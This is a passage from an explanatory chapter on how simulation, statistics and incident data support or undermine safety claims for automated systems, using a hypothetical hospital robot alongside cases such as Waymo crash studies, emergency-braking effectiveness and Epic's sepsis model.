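Suppose 2% of encounters involve someone stepping out of a doorway less than a metre from the robot, and all the hits that still occur with the scanner on happen in these encounters. In 10,000 ordinary runs, there are about 200 doorway encounters and 30 hits. If the developers make doorway encounters half of the 10,000 runs, they get 5,000 of them and about 750 hits. Each hit is then weighted by 0.02/0.5, or 0.04, to correct for the oversampling, which gives a weighted total of 750 × 0.04, or 30. The estimated hit rate is still 0.3%, but its relative standard error drops from about 18% to 3.5%. Ordinary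 sampling would need around 270,000 runs to match that precision.

The method depends heavily on p. If close doorway encounters actually make up 4% of the total, the true hit rate is 0.6%, twice the estimate, and the narrow interval does not reflect this error. The formula also works only if q is above zero for every encounter that could cause harm, because weighting cannot account for a case that the developers never simulate.

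### What the interval leaves out

The simulator contains no glass, but in real use a glass door could deflect the scanner's beam. Suppose that, for this or another reason, the scanner detects nothing in 10% of real encounters, and that these encounters are as dangerous as the rest.

In 10,000 real encounters without the laser stop, the robots would hit 200 people. With it, they would hit 27 people in the 9,000 encounters where the scanner works (0.3%) and 20 in the 1,000 where it detects nothing (2%). That is 47 hits in total, so the laser stop's effectiveness is 1 − 47/200, or about 77%. This is just below the interval of 78% to 90%, which covered only random variation among simulated encounters.

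Running more simulations would only make the developers more confident in a wrong number. With a million encounters and the same hit rates, the interval shrinks to between 84.4% and 85.6%. Spending a day testing a real scanner on glass doors in the corridors would help far more.

### Four ways to set up a test

Bloomfield and colleagues compare four set-ups, which differ in how much of the system and its surroundings is real. For the hospital, these would be the robot's software running on an office computer, a real robot on rollers in front of screens, an empty ward with dummies, and a working ward.

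| Set-up | Control of conditions | Realism | Repeatability | Risk to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All virtual | Very high, including staged accidents | Lowest: sensor data, timing and effects such as bumps or wet surfaces may be wrong | Potentially strong | None |
| Real hardware in a virtual or artificial world | High | The hardware is real but some of its input is not, and users may not behave normally | Potentially strong | Very limited or none |
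| Test track | Lower | Real input, which may include surprises | Much harder | Low for outsiders |
| Open trials | None | Real input and surroundings | Hard | Higher, depending on the precautions |

Simulations also make it easier to locate faults, because developers can record everything. In track tests and open trials, a robot may stop late without anyone being able to work out why.

The TIGARS golf cart project tried the two virtual set-ups. The cart used a learned detector to recognise people and vehicles, stereo cameras to measure distance, and a laser scanner as a safety monitor for the cameras' blind spot. The engineers drove it along a fully virtual road, then put the real cart on rollers in a small test room, with printed panels representing people and cars.

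The virtual road was less repeatable than the table suggests. The simulator could process only about 57 seconds of data per minute, so it fell increasingly behind, and its timing changed from one run to the next. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if the same test gives a different result after a software update, the engineers cannot assume that the update caused it. The simulated laser scanner was also too slow to run in full, so they used only the 15 degrees on either side of straight ahead. This did not affect the planned tests, but it would have ruled out tests with a pedestrian approaching from the side.

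Three problems appeared in the test room that had not appeared in simulation. The detector rarely recognised the car ahead. After a single braking command, the cart could not speed up again until it had stopped completely. The laser scanner sometimes missed an obstacle in the cameras' blind spot, although the engineers had fitted it to detect obstacles there. Even after they moved the obstacle to where the scanner could detect it, their logs showed that the cart braked much later than it should have. The problems came from off-the-shelf equipment that did not behave as the engineers had assumed, not from the control algorithm, which the virtual tests had focused on.

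In the test room, the detector often classified the panel with the printed car as a bed, most likely because of the white space around the picture. A real car has no such border, so this failure is weak evidence of how the cart would perform in traffic.

### How a simulator earns trust

Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, describe two ways a simulator can mislead. If it is easier than reality, it hides failures that the real system would have and creates false confidence. It can also raise false alarms by producing failures that never happen in reality, so that engineers waste time on defects of the simulator.

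A simulator's false alarms are easier to deal with than the failures it misses, because an engineer can try to reproduce a simulated failure on a real robot. Even a crude simulator can therefore be useful for finding faults. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) cites work in which low-fidelity simulation uncovered bugs in a robot's navigation system. A claim that the scanner prevents 85% of hits needs a much better simulator, because it relies on the simulated encounters in which nothing went wrong.

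Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, such as whether a simulated robot with a given speed and braking force stops at the distance calculated from the equations. Validation checks the simulation against the physical world. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) extends validation to a simulator's physics, sensing, delays, contact, human behaviour and failure models, and warns that realistic visuals do not establish that risk estimates carry over to the physical world. For example, a simulated corridor that looks realistic would still give the wrong stopping distance if its floor friction were wrong.

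The developers should validate the simulator on the outcome they intend to make claims about. Suppose they stage 100 encounters between the robot and a dummy in an empty ward and repeat each one in the simulator. The real robot fails to stop in nine. The simulator reproduces four of those failures, misses five, and adds one that did not happen. It misses more than half of the real failures, even though it matches the real result in 94 of the 100 encounters.

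Valid component models don't guarantee a valid simulation, either. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) examines whether a simulation can be judged from the credibility of the models inside it. The golf cart project suggests some caution, since much of the trouble on the virtual road came from the timing between components. The hospital could validate its scanner and brake models separately and still get the delay between them wrong.

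Developers need to state the limits within which they have validated the simulator. The engineers who assessed the wing of the space shuttle Columbia used a model calibrated on pieces of foam hundreds of times smaller than the one that had struck it. NASA later wrote a standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, under which teams grade their results on factors such as verification, validation, input data quality and the treatment of uncertainty. They also have to warn the decision maker if they used a model outside its limits.

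ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for models of medical devices, matches the amount of checking a model needs to the risk of relying on it for a particular decision. The developers first state the question and exactly how they will use the model. They then rate the risk, which depends on how much the model influences the decision and how bad a wrong decision would be. A simulation that only helps the hospital choose a mounting height for the scanner would need modest checks because physical tests will follow, while one that replaces those tests would need far more.

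For automated vehicles, the UN's guidance on test methods and the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles (Implementing Regulation 2022/1426) both include a credibility assessment of the whole chain of simulation tools. It covers how the developer manages the tools, whether the team is competent, what the models assume, and how the developer verified the models and validated them against physical tests. The assessment gives reviewers a good list of questions, but it will reveal that glass is missing from the simulation only if the physical tests include glass.

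Many studies examine the gap between simulated and real results, but their findings are hard to turn into a correction factor. Lambertenghi and colleagues mapped 235 studies on automated driving. About three quarters try to reduce the gap, mostly by making scenarios, road users or sensor data more realistic, and 94% report some form of measurement or validation. Only 61 use measures from more than one of four families: how well the sensor data and perception match, how the vehicle drives, how it moves physically, and safety outcomes. Even those 61 do not establish which mismatches change whether a system passes a test. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies which found that different simulators can give different results for the same driver assistance system, and that failures found in simulation may transfer only partly to a physical vehicle. They give no overall size for the gap in learned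 perception, so the hospital cannot look up how much to subtract from its 85% and will have to measure the gap for its own person detector and scanner.

### Waymo's reconstructed crashes

Fatal crashes are so rare that a company would have to drive billions of miles to show that its vehicles prevent them. Waymo, which runs robotaxis, used simulation to get an earlier answer. (Robotaxis have since driven far enough for analysts to compare their crash rates with human ones, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does.)

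Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021), in *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, started with all 107 fatal collisions in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. They excluded those with missing records, unsuitable vehicles or roads with speed limits above 45 mph, which left 72. An outside engineering firm reconstructed how each vehicle had moved, mainly from police material, without knowing who would use the results or what for. The researchers then replaced one human driver at a time with Waymo's driving software. The software replaced the initiator, whose unexpected move led to the crash, in 52 simulations and the responder, who had to react, in 39.

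If the original driver was speeding and the software replacing them in the simulation obeys the limit, it reaches the junction late and there is no crash to avoid. The researchers therefore adjusted the starting point so that the two vehicles would still collide if neither reacted. They also assumed that the other driver did nothing to avoid the crash, which is usually harsher than reality. They ran each case five times and kept the worst result.

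| Role of the software | Simulations | Avoided | Less severe | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| Responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 (10%) | 3 (8%) |

In all three unchanged cases, another vehicle ran into the back of Waymo's.

The perfect score for initiators is not very surprising, because the human drivers had run red lights, drifted out of their lanes or turned across traffic without enough room. Software that reliably stops at red lights will not cause a red-light crash, and the researchers report that none of these 52 cases required an emergency manoeuvre. The responder cases are a harder test. If they were a random sample of future crashes, the 95% interval around 82% would run from about 67% to 91%.

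Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021), a summary for the public, reports that 100% of crashes were avoided or made less severe, excluding those in which another vehicle struck Waymo's vehicle from behind. This combined figure does not show how widely the reductions in severity varied. In one of the four less severe crashes, the estimated risk of serious injury fell from 11% to 0.7%, but in another it fell only from 48% to 37%.

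The study's main weakness as evidence of effectiveness is that it sampled only crashes that human drivers had. The simulation can show which of those crashes the software would avoid, but not which new ones it would cause that a person would not. Scanlon and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on other methods for those new crashes. They also modelled the sensors at average performance, left out most of the surrounding traffic, and had only dry roads in the sample. Some of the avoided crashes at junctions were near misses that a slightly slower reaction might have turned into collisions.

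The choice of baseline also matters because many of the original drivers were impaired, according to the police, and others may have been distracted. A follow-up paper, *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues), compared the software with a model of a sober driver who always watches the danger, which no real driver does all the time. In the 16 responder cases where the software had needed to brake or swerve urgently, it prevented 12 crashes and the model driver prevented 10. The software reduced the risk of serious injury by 93%, compared with 84% for the model driver.

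On these figures, replacing the attentive driver with the software reduces crashes from six to four, an effectiveness of 33%, and cuts the remaining injury risk from 16% to 7%, an effectiveness of 56%. With only sixteen cases, a difference of two crashes could easily be due to chance. The comparison also deliberately excludes any benefit from careful driving before the conflict, because the model driver starts at the speed and position that Waymo's software had chosen. Such driving had prevented 20 of the 32 crashes that the software avoided as responder. Waymo staff carried out both studies on the company's simulator.

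### Emergency braking: predicted and observed

Automatic emergency braking is a better test of simulation because researchers predicted its benefit before millions of people bought cars with it. *Evidence for the Crash Avoidance Effectiveness of Intelligent and Connected Vehicle Technologies* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) collects estimates from both simulations and crash statistics. A typical simulation study takes 500 to 1,000 crashes from a database, adds models of the braking system and the driver, and counts how many crashes would have been avoided. A statistical study compares the crash records of cars with and without the system. The estimated effectiveness was 40% to 72% in the simulations and 27% to 46% in the crash statistics.

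Tan and colleagues attribute the difference between simulation results and crash statistics to the ideal conditions in the simulations. Crash statistics also reflect how often people use the system, how they drive and what the roads are like. The driver model alone can change the predicted effectiveness considerably. In one simulation study they reviewed, it was 64% if the driver did not brake, 72% with light braking and 85% with full braking.

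Newer data have narrowed the gap for rear-end crashes. PARTS, a partnership of carmakers and the US road safety regulator, linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles to 21.2 million police crash reports. Its *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) reports a 49% reduction overall, rising from 46% for model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% for 2021 to 2023. A later PARTS analysis, *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), found a 55.3% reduction in crashes with moderate or worse injuries. These results are within the simulated range. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, had already found that automatic braking with a warning halved rear-end crashes (IIHS, *Advanced driver assistance*), so the older gap may partly reflect which studies the reviewers included.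 PARTS also counted every car built with the system, even if the driver had switched it off, so its figures are probably somewhat low.

Simulations have predicted much larger benefits for pedestrians than PARTS measured on real roads. In *Holistic pedestrian safety assessment for average males and females*, a generic braking system avoided 82.5% of simulated pedestrian accidents. Haus, Sherony and Gabler (2019), in *Estimated benefit of automated emergency braking systems for vehicle–pedestrian crashes*, predicted that the best system they modelled would cut the risk of death by 84% to 87%. That system braked 1.5 seconds before impact and had no processing delay. PARTS measured an 8.5% reduction in single-vehicle frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. For fatal or serious crashes, the estimated reduction was 10.0%, but the interval included no effect.

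| Type of crash | Simulated | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 40–72% (all types of target crash in Tan and colleagues) | 49% (PARTS) |
| With pedestrians | 82.5% of accidents avoided, generic system | 8.5%, including cyclists and others (PARTS) |

The figures in each row measure slightly different things. The simulated pedestrian systems were idealised designs, not the ones in the cars that PARTS counted, and a system can save a life by slowing the car without preventing the crash. However, PARTS also found only a small effect on the most serious crashes, so the choice of measure is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

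Detection is a more likely explanation. In *Automatic Emergency Braking Sensor Configuration Effect on the Detection of U.S. Pedestrians*, Haus, Sherony and Gabler varied only the simulated sensor. The narrowest field of view could detect 58% of pedestrians and the widest up to 99%. In *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk*, Cicchino (2022) compared cars with and without the system. The system reduced pedestrian crash risk by about a third in daylight or under street lights, but not on unlit roads at night, where more than a third of pedestrian deaths happen. A simulation that assumes sensors work equally well by day and night would not show this difference. A US rule will require the systems to work in the dark, though the regulator wants to delay it until 2031.

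The simulations correctly predicted that emergency braking prevents crashes, and their estimates were roughly right for rear-end crashes, where the sensor has to detect a large vehicle straight ahead. Pedestrians are harder to detect because they are smaller and step in from the side, often in the dark. The highest prediction of avoided pedestrian crashes was about ten times what PARTS measured. A simulated benefit is therefore best read as what the control could achieve if it detects things as well as it does in the simulation, and it is least reliable as a forecast where detection is hardest.

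The hospital's 85% depends on the same kind of assumption. Before relying on that figure, the developers should measure how often the real scanner misses people near glass, in low light and at floor level, and put those rates into the simulator. They should also write down how many collisions they expect in the first six months, so that the hospital can compare the prediction with the actual number.

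## Feedback from service

Once the robots work among patients and visitors, the hospital can compare the collisions its developers predicted with the ones that happen. Nobody has to model the glass doors or guess how often people step out of doorways. But people face the risk before anyone can count the harm, and many other things in the building change during the count.

Bloomfield and colleagues suggest using incident and accident reports to find hazards and causes that the original analysis missed, and feedback on performance to judge the controls. One report is enough to reveal a missed hazard, such as a robot rolling into an open lift shaft. Judging a control requires counts, a measure of exposure and something to compare them with.

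### Who notices what

The robots' logs record every trip, stop and scanner reading, but they omit anything the sensors miss. If the laser beam passes under a patient's outstretched leg and the bump is too light to register, the trip looks normal in the log.

Porters and nurses notice things that the log doesn't record, and they file incident and near-miss reports if the form is short and they don't expect blame. Complaints from patients and visitors, often about being startled or crowded, may be the first sign that people are avoiding collisions by jumping out of the way. Repairs can reveal contacts that nobody reported, as when a technician replaces four scraped bumpers in a month. Outsiders also see things that an operator does not. For example, cameras on school buses recorded robotaxis driving past the buses.

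The hospital can use the overlap between the logs and staff reports to estimate how many contacts with people are missing from both. Suppose eight contacts appear in the logs, six in staff reports, and four in both. Staff reported half of the contacts in the logs. If they reported half of all contacts, the total is 12. The hospital knows of ten different contacts, so about two are missing from both sources. This assumes that staff are equally likely to report a contact whether or not it appears in the logs. A light brush is easy to miss in both, so the true total is probably higher.

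### From an event to evidence

Suppose a robot brushes a visitor's heel outside the pharmacy. The hospital has to take several steps before this event can support or weaken a claim:

1. **Detect it.** A bump sensor registers the contact, or somebody reports it.
2. **Classify it.** A reviewer decides under written rules whether it was a contact, a near miss or neither, and how bad the injury was. Ideally the reviewer does not know which controls the robot had.
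3. **Tie it to a version.** The record gives the software, the scanner settings, the map and the state of the corridor.
4. **Divide by exposure.** The hospital counts contacts per operating hour or per encounter with a person.
5. **Compare it with a baseline.** This could be the same robots before a change, or porters pushing trolleys.
6. **Update the hazard log.** The team revises the likelihood, adds a cause or questions a control.

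A real event can pass through the first three steps quickly. On 23 January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), a notice from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), records that Waymo told the agency the same day and filed its formal report on 28 January. NHTSA opened an investigation that day into the company's fifth-generation driving system, which it estimated was in 3,067 vehicles. One injury cannot provide a rate, but it was enough to raise the question of whether the car had been cautious enough for a street near a school at drop-off time.

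Feedback from service can lead to changes in a system before a final fix is ready. In May 2026 NHTSA acknowledged a recall of 3,791 Waymo driving systems because the software could slow down for standing water on a faster road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), Waymo had tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development. Because the cars now spend less time in bad weather, a drop in flood incidents after that date, even to zero, would be good for passengers but weak evidence that the software had learned to recognise deep water.

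### Twelve contacts, then three

Suppose 50 robots, each working 16 hours a day, touch people 12 times in 50 days, or 40,000 operating hours. The hospital then fits a second, higher laser beam to detect outstretched legs, and the robots touch people three times over the next 40,000 hours. Contacts have fallen by 1 − 3/12, or 75%.

If the second beam had no effect, each of the 15 contacts would be equally likely to fall in either period, like the toss of a coin. Fifteen tosses produce three heads or fewer only 1.8% of the time, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

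The size of the effect is much less certain. If the contact rate after the change is r times the rate before it, each contact has a probability of r/(1 + r) of falling in the second period. The developers use the standard exact method (Clopper–Pearson) to calculate a 95% confidence interval for this probability from 3 contacts out of 15, which gives 4.3% to 48.1%. Those limits correspond to an r of about 0.05 to 0.93, so the reduction could be anywhere from about 7% to 95%.

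Two and a half months earlier, the same developers might have expected an 85% reduction in contacts based on a simulation. The service data are consistent with that figure, but equally consistent with 20%. If the hospital ran each period for 500 days and recorded 120 contacts in the first and 30 in the second, the interval would narrow to roughly 63% to 83%. The developers could instead use Bayesian updating to combine the simulation with the first 15 contacts, but the service data would then no longer be an independent check on the simulation.

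### When nothing has happened

Serious injuries should be much rarer than contacts, and the hospital may go years without one. Suppose the true rate is λ injuries per hour and injuries happen independently. The probability of seeing none in n hours is:

P(no injuries) = e^(−λn)

If serious injuries occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in n hours is e^(−λn), which falls to 5% when λn is about 3. If the robots complete n hours without a serious injury, the hospital can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n per hour. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

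To show that the robots cause fewer than one serious injury per million hours, the hospital needs 3 million hours of operation without a serious injury. Its 50 robots work about 292,000 hours a year, so this takes a little over ten years. If one serious injury happens in that time, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours, or 16 years. The robots would also have to stay the same throughout, and no hospital would leave their software unchanged for ten years to complete this test.

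In *Driving to Safety*, a study for RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied the same reasoning to cars. American drivers were then involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no worse, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. That would take a fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 mph, about twelve and a half years. Estimating the actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. In *AI vs. Human Drivers*, Schneier cites the study's argument that developers will need measures other than side-by-side comparisons.

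In 2016 those distances looked out of reach, but by the end of June 2026 Waymo alone had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That total does not complete the test, which requires one unchanged system to drive 275 million miles without a death. Waymo's total combines miles from many software releases. The company does not report a separate rate for fatal crashes because, it says, it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result.

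### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Injuries and police-reported crashes are already common enough to compare. The latest comparisons all concern Waymo, because it is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026). Researchers can count other companies' crashes but can't calculate crash rates without the mileage.

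*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the main independent study, conducted for IIHS. The researchers' hardest task was making the robotaxi and human crash counts comparable. Robotaxi operators had to report almost any contact, even a parking gate's arm striking a car, while human drivers often report nothing. The researchers merged 1,692 federal records into 977 incidents, then removed those that were off public roads, were not really crashes or happened under manual driving. They read the descriptions of the remaining 736 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 22%.

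Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million on similar types of road. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% interval of 60% to 75%.

Waymo's own comparison is more recent and more favourable. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death. The second figure implies about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Insurance claims provide another measure that does not depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with two baselines, all drivers and drivers of recent cars with modern safety features.

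| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% in police-reportable crashes, 81% in injury crashes |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes, weighted towards the streets Waymo uses | 82% in injury crashes, 95% in serious or fatal ones |
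| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All drivers | 88% in property claims, 92% in injury claims |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Drivers of recent cars | 86% in property claims, 90% in injury claims |

The choice of baseline matters most in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, including Oakland, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's baseline for San Francisco is 6.71, over five times as high. Waymo gives more weight to the busier streets its cars use and raises the human figure because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes. Waymo's cars had a rate of 0.67 in the city, which is 90% below Waymo's baseline but 47% below that of Teoh and colleagues. The two baselines also cover different years, so neither percentage is exact. Waymo's is probably the closer match for location, since its cars were not operating in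 Oakland in those years. The adjustment for unreported crashes matters less. Without it, the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall from 82% to about 74%.

Many of the cars are also empty, which leaves fewer people to injure in a crash. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that nearly half of Waymo's miles in California carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* measures the effect across several operators. In driverless crashes above a certain severity, 28% involved an injury, compared with 66% of similar human crashes. When the analysis includes only occupied robotaxis, the figure rises to 44%, which removes about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbag deployments are also down by 82%, and airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car. This is good evidence that empty cars don't explain the whole fall in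 injuries, although they probably explain some of it.

Some results come from too few crashes to be strong evidence. Teoh and colleagues found a slightly higher crash rate in Austin than for human drivers, based on two crashes. Their rate for crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than for human drivers, but it was based on three crashes, and the interval ranged from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo's larger and later dataset has nine crashes in which cyclists were injured, compared with 65 expected from its baseline.

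Critics also object to using the average human driver as the standard, since that average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it does not make a car "safe". A report by Impact NYC compared Waymo with professional drivers instead, and found that Waymo had fewer injury crashes than New York's for-hire cars but a significantly higher rate of serious ones. Miller, in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, says that finding is wrong. Waymo argues that no public data exist for a full comparison with taxis or human ride-hailing. Serious crashes are so rare that reclassifying one or two can change the rate considerably.

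The results apply only to Waymo in the places where it has driven. Quartz (2026) reports the criticism that its cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance, and Waymo notes that its cities have little snow. Three comparisons using different methods all find fewer crashes, and even the least favourable of the large ones finds a reduction of more than half. This is strong evidence that the service as a whole causes fewer crashes than the driving it is compared with, but it does not show how much any one control inside the car contributes.

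### Counts that don't match

Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) warn in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* that regulators collect most incident data to spot problems, but people then use it to rank systems. They describe four kinds of mismatch: the event counted may not represent safety, exposure data may be missing, the places compared may differ, and the operator may control what gets recorded.

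*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculates 1.67 incidents per million autonomous miles, close to the rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes for human drivers, but urges caution about the comparison. The incidents come from several jurisdictions and include near misses and software faults, while the miles come only from California. The hospital would make the same mistake if it counted contacts in every building but divided them by the hours that robots worked in the main building alone.

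Towing can be a misleading sign of a serious crash, though researchers often use it as one. Operators tow a robotaxi that cannot restart its automated driving, even if the damage is minor. In the federal robotaxi data, *Where ADS Crashes Differ* finds 791 crashes in which only the robotaxi was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage alone should produce the opposite pattern, because robotaxis are usually the stationary vehicle that somebody else hits.

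Operators also write the crash descriptions. When a language model read them to decide who had hit whom, it identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded contact points indicated that the robotaxi was the striking vehicle. The model followed the operator's framing despite instructions to use only the geometry of the impact. A hospital that lets the robots' manufacturer write the incident summaries should also keep the raw recordings.

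### Reports that nobody files

Under-reporting distorts a comparison most when it changes at the same time as the control. Suppose the hospital fits the second beam and trains staff to report near misses in the same week. Near-miss reports double, and the beam appears to have made things worse. A year later, the beam can appear to have made things better because staff have grown used to the robots and no longer report a brush against the ankle. The hospital can reduce this problem by comparing outcomes that leave a record whether or not staff report them, such as bump sensor readings or emergency department visits.

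Near misses are the hardest to count, because often only one person knows about them. If a nurse steps back just in time, the robot may log a normal trip. The developers can search the logs for every time a robot passed within 30 cm of a person at more than walking pace. This count doesn't rely on anyone's memory, but it leaves out people the sensors failed to detect.

Researchers who searched medicine's large reporting system for devices for AI failures found little they could use. Handley, Krevat and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about devices that use AI. They judged that 108 (25%) might involve the AI. Another 148 (34%) did not contain enough information to tell. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed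 AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports to 823 devices, but a handful of products accounted for nearly all of the reports. They concluded that the reporting system was inadequate for judging whether such devices are safe and effective. A device with no reports may be safe, little used, or failing in ways that no one connects with the software.

Recalls are stronger evidence than reports because somebody has confirmed a fault. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) counted 182 recalls affecting 60 of 950 FDA-authorised devices. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials. Early recalls could mean that the evidence before launch was limited, or that companies watch new products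 closely. Neither recalls nor reports can give a failure rate without the number of patients each device examined.

### Fixes that follow a bad spell

The fall from 12 contacts to three may partly reflect when the hospital demanded a fix. If the usual number is six per 50 days, chance alone will produce 12 or more in about 2% of 50-day periods. A manufacturer with robots in 50 similar hospitals should therefore expect about one hospital to have such a period every 50 days, and to demand a fix after it.

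Its next period would probably have had about six contacts even without a fix. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Measured against six, a fall to three is a 50% reduction instead of 75%. The interval calculated earlier does not account for this error, because it assumes that the hospital picked the first period without looking at the result.

A longer history before the fix gives a better baseline. Better still, the manufacturer can install the second beam in a random order, so that some hospitals with recent bad spells get it in March and others in June. The hospitals still waiting then show how much of the improvement would have happened without the second beam, including the effect of anything else that changed that spring.

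Tesla's Autopilot recall shows how hard it can be to establish that a fix worked. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed but requires the driver to pay attention. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because the system did not do enough to keep drivers attentive, and sent out a software update with more warnings and checks. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a formal query into whether this remedy was adequate. The agency had identified 20 crashes involving cars that already had the update. It also noted that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. The next month its investigators wrote to Tesla that they could not find a difference between the warnings before and after the update. In late 2025 the query was still open and NHTSA had not published a conclusion.

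Those 20 crashes alone cannot show whether the remedy reduced risk. That would take the miles driven on Autopilot before and after the update, on similar roads, and a consistent way of finding the crashes. Because one setting is opt-in, a record that a car received the software does not show that the driver switched that setting on. The hospital should similarly check that the second beam is active on each robot, not just that a technician fitted it.

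### Warnings that remove their own evidence

A successful warning makes the event it predicted less likely to happen. Suppose 100 patients are about to deteriorate, and a monitor correctly flags 80 of them. Doctors treat those 80 early, and 60 recover without a crisis. The records then show 40 crises, of which the monitor predicted 20. Its sensitivity, the share of cases it catches, appears to be 50% when it is 80%, and its 60 most useful warnings look like false alarms. If the hospital raised the alarm threshold because of these records, it could make the monitor less useful.

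Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which prompt antibiotics can matter. Epic, an American company that makes patient-record software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold they examined, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

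They also calculated how often the model gave a patient with sepsis a higher score than a patient without it. The figure was 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% Epic had reported and the 50% expected by chance.

The disappearing crises described above can't easily explain such a poor result, because the researchers counted all sepsis cases, not only the deaths that treatment might prevent. Later work suggests that doctors' actions had, if anything, made the model look better than it was. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined about 77,000 hospital stays. The model ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when the researchers used scores from the whole stay. This fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. Much of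 the model's apparent accuracy came from the recorded actions of doctors who already suspected sepsis. In 2022 Epic revised the model, stopped using antibiotic orders as an input, and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients.

A model that is bad at spotting sepsis early can still prompt staff to act faster on the cases it does flag. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) tested whether sepsis alerts helped in one emergency department by randomly choosing for which of 598 patients the staff and a pharmacist would see them. Patients whose alerts were visible received antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours for the others. Because the choice was random, doctors' reactions could not distort the comparison. The trial measured the alerts together with the pharmacist's help, in one hospital, so it doesn't contradict the Michigan findings.

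After a year in which the scanner has stopped the hospital's robots 5,000 times and nobody has been hurt, a manager may conclude that the stops are unnecessary and only delay the medicine rounds. The developers can test this by replaying a sample of the stops in the simulator without the scanner and counting how many would have ended in a collision. Switching off half the scanners at random would also test it, but would be hard to defend ethically. Before a new control goes live, the developers can run it silently, logging when it would have acted, while the existing controls stay in force.

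### Measurements that reopen a claim

Many organisations collect service data without deciding in advance what results would change their minds. A safety performance indicator is a measurement tied to a specific claim in the safety case, with a threshold at which the claim is reopened. A chart of contacts per month becomes such an indicator only when someone has written down which claim it tests and how many contacts would cast doubt on it. UL 4600, the American safety standard for autonomous products, uses these indicators widely.

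For the robots, the hospital might use these:

| Claim | Measurement | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops when the scanner sends no data | Trips in which a robot kept moving for more than half a second without scanner data | 1 |
| With the second beam, robots touch people no more than 3 times per 40,000 hours | Contacts per 40,000 hours | 7 |
| The simulated encounters match the real corridors | Share of encounters in which someone steps out of a doorway less than a metre away | 3% (the simulation assumed 2%) |
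| Staff reports give a usable count of contacts | Share of contacts in the logs that nobody reported | 50% |

The first threshold can be a single event, because one robot that carries on without data disproves the claim. The third threshold tests an assumption behind the simulation's 85% figure, and could reveal a problem before anyone is hurt.

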